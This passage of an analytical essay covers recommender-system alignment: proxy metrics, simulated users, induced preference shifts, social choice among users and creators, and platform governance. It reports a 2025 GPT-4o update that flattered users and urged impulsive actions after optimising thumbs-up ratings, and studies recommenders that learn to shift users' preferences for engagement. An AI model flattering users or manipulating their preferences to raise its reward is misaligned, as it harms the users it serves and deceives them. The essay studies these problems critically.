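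Explicit feedback can fail too. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

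The new model generally did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no pre-launch evaluation tracked sycophancy, and the company released the update. It began to roll the update back on April 28, three days after completing the release.

A thumbs-up is closer to a survey answer than to a click, so replacing behavior with stated opinion doesn't end proxy gaming. The case is imperfect evidence about ratings, because OpenAI released several changes together. In its first explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily instead. This is close to what Boutilier recommends for recommender systems, and it leaves the same problem of how to measure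 long-term satisfaction.

### The limits of simulated users

Experiments on real users are slow and can expose people to bad systems, so researchers increasingly use simulated users, which today are usually language models playing customers. Boutilier is the last author of two 2026 papers that examine how far to trust these simulated users.

For ConvApparel, Meshi and colleagues collected 4,146 conversations from 897 people, who talked to either a helpful chatbot or a deliberately bad one that misread keywords and focused on trivial details. The researchers then built three simulated shoppers. One followed written instructions, another also received three similar human conversations at each turn, and the third was fine-tuned on the human conversations. A classifier trained to tell simulated conversations from human ones was right 99% of the time, and one that used only words and word pairs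 was right 92% of the time.

The two simulators that drew on human data were still better than the one given only instructions. When the team gave these two data only from conversations with the good chatbot and then had them talk to the bad one, the simulators showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people had. The paper leaves open how realistic a simulator must be before a system trained on it works well for real users.

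Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, identify a subtler problem. Developers often want to simulate a particular kind of user, such as a frustrated one. They commonly label finished conversations by outcome and train the simulator to act out the label. But the outcome depended partly on the chatbot in those conversations. Suppose customers buy 80% of the time when a chatbot offers item 1 and 20% of the time when it offers item 0, and the old chatbot offered each equally often. Half of the recorded conversations then end in a purchase. A new chatbot that always offers item 1 would succeed 80% of the time with real customers, but the simulator still acts out "purchase" in half of its conversations, so the new chatbot appears no better than the old one. Testing a recommender system on simulated users labeled "ends up satisfied" has the same flaw, because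 the label determines the result before the test begins.

The errors also grow as conversations get longer. With chatbots that the standard simulator had not been trained on, the variance in how much simulated users wrote was 1.76 times the human figure in two-turn conversations and 7.19 times in conversations of six or more turns. Tennenholtz and colleagues propose labeling only traits that users have before the conversation starts, updating the user's state at each turn from what has happened so far, or giving the simulator a description of how the chatbot behaves. A simulator that combined the last two methods stayed within about 7% of the human variance at every length. But testers lose some control, since they can ask for an impatient customer but can't guarantee that the customer ends up frustrated.

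Even with these repairs, simulated satisfaction may still be unrealistic. A language model labels the user's state at each turn, including emotions, by reading transcripts, and in ConvApparel that kind of judgment tracked shoppers' own reports only weakly. The conversations also last only a few turns, whereas Boutilier and his co-authors want to plan over thousands of recommendations.

### Why an imperfect measure can still help

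Defenders of survey-based ranking can reply that engagement is a proxy too, and that a second proxy is useful if it fails in different cases. The habit variant illustrates this. Suppose the service multiplies engagement by satisfaction, much as Christakopoulou and colleagues do with predicted ratings, and measures satisfaction correctly. A myopic service still recommends chocolate every time, because 10*hs* is larger than 6*hs*, and satisfaction still falls toward zero. A service that plans far ahead avoids this, because its reward would fall toward zero too. It does best with slightly more than half chocolate, which keeps satisfaction a little above 0.4. The long horizon that Boutilier wants therefore protects the user once satisfaction is part of the reward, though not fully, since satisfaction started at 0.5.

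The month-long test by Christakopoulou and colleagues is the most direct evidence for the reply, because the control used engagement alone and users' actual survey answers improved. Those answers were ratings of items users had recently consumed, so they don't measure how well users' lives were going. Milli and colleagues also cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven content-ranking platforms agreed that using surveys about individual items in ranking can improve user retention. This is testimony from insiders, but it suggests that on some platforms satisfaction affects whether people come back, as the original chocolate and kale model assumes.

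Platforms that use such surveys still rank mainly by engagement. Milli and colleagues say this is because survey answers are rare and hard to predict, and because companies that depend on advertising have an incentive to keep people on the platform longer.

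## When preferences change or conflict

Even a platform that could measure exactly how much each user liked each item would face two problems. Its recommendations may change what people like, and serving one person well may leave someone else worse off.

### Learning about items and changing tastes

A listener who has never heard of a pianist may love the pianist's record the first time a service plays it. Her taste may not have changed, and she may have learned only that the record exists. Someone who has never listened to opera may have no opinion of it and form one over a few evenings, partly depending on which operas the service picks. A third listener liked folk for years but finds it dull after a year in which the service kept playing dance music.

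Boutilier and colleagues discuss the opera case as preference construction, a term from behavioral economics. Users often don't know a catalog well enough to have fully formed preferences, so using the system helps shape those preferences. They add that the system may also change users' preferences over time. In a footnote, they suggest that some of what people call preference construction is closer to the pianist case, where someone applies settled tastes to new knowledge.

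The difference matters because Boutilier's models judge welfare by the user's own preferences. The pianist's new fan would apply the same standard before and after the change. The opera listener had no earlier preference to override, though the service helped form the new one. The folk listener is the hard case, since his earlier and later selves disagree about whether the year went well. Yet the behavioral data could look much alike in all three cases, with each user playing more of something they didn't use to play. Boutilier and his co-authors raise the issue but don't offer a way to tell the cases apart.

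*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which concerns AI systems that learn from people's moral judgments, distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes in preference. It counts preference construction as legitimate because later decisions reflect better-formed preferences. Telling the two apart requires knowing what caused the change, which is a problem for a recommender system that may be part of the cause.

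### Making users easier to satisfy

Adding satisfaction to the reward limited the damage in the earlier habit example, where engagement rose as satisfaction fell. But a system can also raise satisfaction by changing what satisfies the user. If dance fans are easier to please than folk fans, perhaps because the catalog has more for them, a service that plans a year ahead has an incentive to turn folk fans into dance fans. The listener may end up happier with the service and would truthfully say so in a survey.

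*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated this kind of incentive. It represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle and started everyone near 130°. Users chose less randomly if their preferences lay near 80° or 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. Their preferences changed according to a model adapted from economics, in which people drift toward preferences they expect the system to serve well but still give some weight to their present ones.

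The team judged the value of the items users chose against three sets of preferences: those users had at the time, those they started with, and the "natural" preferences they would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
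| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system did 31% better than the myopic one, measured by users' current preferences. Users' eventual choices had slightly negative value when measured by their initial preferences. The myopic system pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

The penalty gives the other two standards equal weight in the reward. It reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by 30%, which the paper describes as slight. The system was now training on the other two standards, so its large gains on them are less surprising than they look.

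The team repeated the exercise with a user model learned only from simulated recommendations and choices, the kind of data a real platform has. The penalized system still scored much higher, with a true combined score of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalized system. The learned model ranked the two correctly but overestimated the unpenalized system's score at 7.17.

The researchers chose a setup that rewards manipulation, and they say real settings may not, so the experiment can't show how common the problem is. The penalty can also apply to good changes in preference. It would count against a service that helped someone discover a love of opera if random recommendations would never have done so.

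### Which preferences should decide

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine which preferences a system should serve. They extend the Markov decision process so that the reward depends on the person's "cognitive state", written *θ*, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change *θ* as well as the outside world. The same event may then have different rewards under different values of *θ*, so "maximize reward" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies which *θ* to use when evaluating events.

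Their main example is Bob, who at first values being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values them at +100. They say reinforcement-learning recommenders implicitly score each step by the user's preferences at that moment. Such a system would lose 100 on Bob's first exposure and gain 100 on every later one, so converting him yields a net gain from the third step onward.

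This directly challenges Boutilier's call for longer horizons. The authors prove a general version for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. If the best average reward after the change exceeds the best available without it, a long enough horizon always makes the change optimal. But they also show that a short horizon can cause harm. Clickbait works much like chocolate, with lost trust as the delayed harm, and they note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Bob's conversion is closer to the habit example, where planning ahead made matters worse.

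They then compare eight possible targets and find a flaw in each.

| What the system aims for | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Reward by the user's preferences at each moment | Favors converting Bob |
| Reward by the user's final preferences | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Reward by the user's initial preferences | Can lock those preferences in |
| Reward by the preferences the user would have had without the system | Gives up on improving them, and can still cause unwanted influence |
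| Reward at each moment, with a ban on influencing preferences | Often permits little except inaction |
| The next response only | Still favors clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Reward by one "correct" set of preferences | Somebody has to choose the set |
| An improvement on inaction by every set of preferences the user could reach | Often permits only inaction |

Following a person's initial preferences can also leave them with a life they hate. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he became one. An assistant that serves his initial preference would make him a poet and keep him one even though he hated it.

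The last target in the table is the paper's own proposal. In Bob's case, only inaction passes the test. Inaction is also hard to define for a recommender system, since a music service, for example, has to play something.

They also point out that people's intuitions can reverse when the story changes but the mathematics stays the same. If the example were piano practice, which a beginner hates and a player loves, instead of conspiracy theories, many people would welcome the push. Because the numbers are the same in both cases, no formula based on them alone can rate one as acceptable and the other as unacceptable.

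Later work has mostly accepted this diagnosis. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that the cautious test "collapses alignment into triviality" unless someone adds standards for judging preference changes, and it proposes that designers also set out to govern those changes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the criticism to personalization, which targets the user's currently inferred preferences and so neglects changes in the person and in society. Under either proposal, someone still has to judge which changes are good.

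### Evidence from real platforms

Stray and colleagues, including Boutilier, concede that a recommender system might shift preferences in ways that increase engagement but harm something else people value. They say this may be a particular concern for reinforcement learning, which could learn to make users more predictable. In the same paper, they also call it a promising way to serve users' long-term interests.

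They cite several simulations in which recommendations polarize users, and suggest that the effect could be robust because the simulations differ in design. That seems generous, since they describe such models as assuming a feedback loop in which narrower recommendations shift preferences further. Agreement among the simulations is therefore weak evidence that real people behave this way.

The field evidence they review is mixed. The four-week break from social media that improved Americans' reported well-being also slightly reduced their polarization on political issues, but an attempted replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina found that a measure of ethnic hostility rose. Audits of Google News, Facebook's News Feed and Apple News found no echo chambers. Consumption of far-right videos on YouTube between 2016 and 2019 followed patterns found across the wider web. Twitter's ranking reduced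 consumption of more politically extreme material compared with a chronological feed. Researchers have also used bots to show that engaging with a topic leads to more recommendations about it, but these studies can't show whether recommendations change people's preferences, because bots have none.

Most of these studies concern politics, and many measure what people saw or consumed rather than what they came to want. Boutilier and his co-authors maintain that most deployed systems are myopic. If so, the studies also provide little evidence about what a system that plans months ahead would learn to do.

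### Two creators and eight users

Conflicts between users can arise even if nobody's preferences change. Boutilier and colleagues give an example with two creators and eight users, five of whom prefer the first creator and three the second. A creator who attracts fewer than four users in any period quits. If the service matches every user with their preferred creator, the second creator attracts only three users and quits, leaving those users with their less preferred creator from then on.

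But one of the five likes both creators almost equally. If the service sends that user to the second creator, each creator has four users and both stay.

In an invented example, four users each get 10 units of utility per period from the first creator, and the nearly indifferent user gets 6 from the first or 5.5 from the second. The other three each get 10 from the second creator and 2 from the first. Giving everyone their best match yields 76 units in the first period and 52 in every period after that. Sending the nearly indifferent user to the second creator yields 75.5 in every period, which is half a unit less in the first period and 23.5 more in each later one. A service that planned further ahead for each user separately wouldn't find this solution, because the three who benefit can't keep their creator in business on their own.

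Mladenov and colleagues turned the idea into a general method in their 2020 paper. Each creator needs a minimum amount of engagement per period. The method sets the share of each type of request sent to each creator, maximizing users' total utility while giving every creator it uses that minimum. The problem resembles deciding which warehouses to keep open. Solving it exactly is impractical at scale, so the researchers solve a simplified version, in which a creator can be partly "open", and round the result. If demand is steady, repeating the same plan every period gives the highest long-run average utility.

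They tested the method in simulation. In one set of tests, utility fell as the distance between a user's request and the creator's topic grew, so the highest possible score was 0. When some topics were much more popular than others, the myopic service averaged −5.68 and kept about 34 creators, while the new method averaged −3.40 and kept 42. With evenly spread topics, the myopic service scored −2.41 and the new method −1.23. The new method also did better in simulations based on film ratings and on Twitter's follower network. The objective counted only users' utility, so the method kept the extra creators because they benefited users.

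Some of the best-off users ended up worse off. The largest individual loss was about 60% of average welfare when every recommendation counted fully, but 40% when extra recommendations to the same user added little, because people who already have plenty of good matches then give up less when the service redirects them.

The model assumes that the service knows everyone's tastes, that those tastes are fixed, and that creators either stay or quit. Real creators might also bargain. If the service asks how large an audience they need, they have a reason to exaggerate, although asking for too much may leave them with no audience. Boutilier and his co-authors therefore turn to mechanism design. Stray and colleagues reported in 2022 that such methods were not yet in practical use.

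### Adding up utilities and protecting individuals

The original example has an easy solution because one user is nearly indifferent. If instead all five fans of the first creator got 10 units from that creator and nothing from the second, keeping the second creator would require a real sacrifice. The table shows long-run averages per period, with each user's loss measured against always getting their favorite.

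| Policy | Total utility | Worst-off user | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the second creator quit | 56 | 2 | 8 |
| Redirect the same user every time | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| Redirect each of the five in turn | 70 | 8 | 2 |

Boutilier and colleagues describe several social choice functions that could decide such cases. A utilitarian function maximizes the sum of utilities, and in this example it scores sacrificing one person permanently and sharing the burden among five equally. A maxmin function maximizes the utility of the worst-off person, so it ranks taking turns higher. A third approach maximizes the sum but limits or penalizes each person's loss, which also favors taking turns. They also mention choosing at random whom to redirect, which similarly spreads the burden.

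Sharing the burden doesn't always reconcile the rules. Suppose seven users prefer the first creator and only one prefers the second. Three of the seven must now give up their favorite in each period to keep the second creator. If the seven take turns, keeping that creator lowers total utility from 72 to 50 but raises the worst-off user's utility from 2 to about 5.7. The second creator therefore quits under the utilitarian function but stays under the maxmin function. A rule capping each user's loss at 3 would be impossible to satisfy, because the largest loss is 8 if the creator quits and about 4.3 if the creator stays.

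Mladenov and colleagues avoid this deadlock by subtracting a multiple of the largest loss from the total. Here the creator stays if the multiple is above about 5.9. The mathematics can't determine what the multiple should be or what baseline to use when measuring a loss.

All these sums depend on 10 units meaning the same for one user as for another. Economists can often avoid the problem by using money as a common scale, but recommender systems often can't charge or pay people to settle such conflicts.

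Some harms may also fall outside users' individual preferences. Two groups of users might each enjoy their own news while public debate suffers. Boutilier and his co-authors would allow a penalty for this in the social choice function. They see no harm in one group listening to electro-house and another to indie folk, though, so someone has to decide which divisions matter.

### What Arrow's theorem implies

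In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking can meet four conditions at once. The method must work for any set of individual rankings. If everyone ranks A above B, the collective ranking must too. The collective order of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two. No single person's ranking may always prevail.

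Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking when people's preferences conflict. Suppose three equal groups rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences are circular.

Boutilier and colleagues conclude that it is pointless to look for a universal social choice function based on principles nobody could dispute. They add that combining preferences can still work. The theorem implies that any method other than dictatorship will do something unreasonable for some set of preferences, but it doesn't imply that such cases are common.

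Arrow's theorem applies less directly to their proposal than this suggests, because it covers methods that use only rankings, while the functions they discuss use the strength of each preference. If strengths can be compared between people, adding up utilities meets all four conditions, and so does maximizing the utility of the worst off. This comparability is an assumption, though, and the choice between the two functions remains open.

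### Who decides

Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz call this choice "the elephant in the room". They ask who should help shape the social choice function and who should make the final decision, but leave both questions open. An engineer who balances several goals for one client can ask the client about the trade-offs, whereas a social choice function imposes trade-offs on people who may reject them. Even its designers would struggle to predict its effects on a real platform.

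Stray and colleagues likewise find no widely agreed process for resolving these trade-offs. A vote wouldn't remove the designers' influence, because someone must first decide what people vote on and whose preferences count. They write that "there is more to democracy than voting systems" and suggest user juries and other ways of involving the people affected. In one project they cite, such people helped design a system that matched surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and food banks, though a global video platform would have far more interests to represent.

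For now, the platform decides how to handle changing or conflicting preferences, and it has a commercial interest in that decision. Boutilier and colleagues argue that an explicit social choice function would force designers to spell out their trade-offs, but those designers usually work for the company. The researchers list advertisers, regulators and rival platforms among the parties with a stake in the system, but not the operator itself.

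Mladenov and colleagues assume that, over long horizons, a platform maximizes engagement by maximizing users' utility. If that is true, much of the conflict between the company and its users disappears. The habit example is a case where it is false. Even where the assumption holds, it gives the company a reason to care about users as a whole, but not to protect a small group whose departure would barely reduce total engagement. Carroll and colleagues (2024) add that even a company devoted entirely to its users would struggle to avoid unwanted influence, and that commercial pressure makes this harder.

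An explicit social choice function would at least give outsiders something to check. Stray and colleagues warn of a possible conflict of interest if companies choose which measurements to disclose. They also object that a draft of the European Union's Digital Services Act required platforms to reveal the "main parameters" of their recommender systems when it isn't clear what a main parameter is. A social choice function would be more informative than a list of weights. But a company could publish an admirable function and still rank items by whatever earns the most money. To find out, outsiders would need access to the platform's data and probably experiments on the platform.
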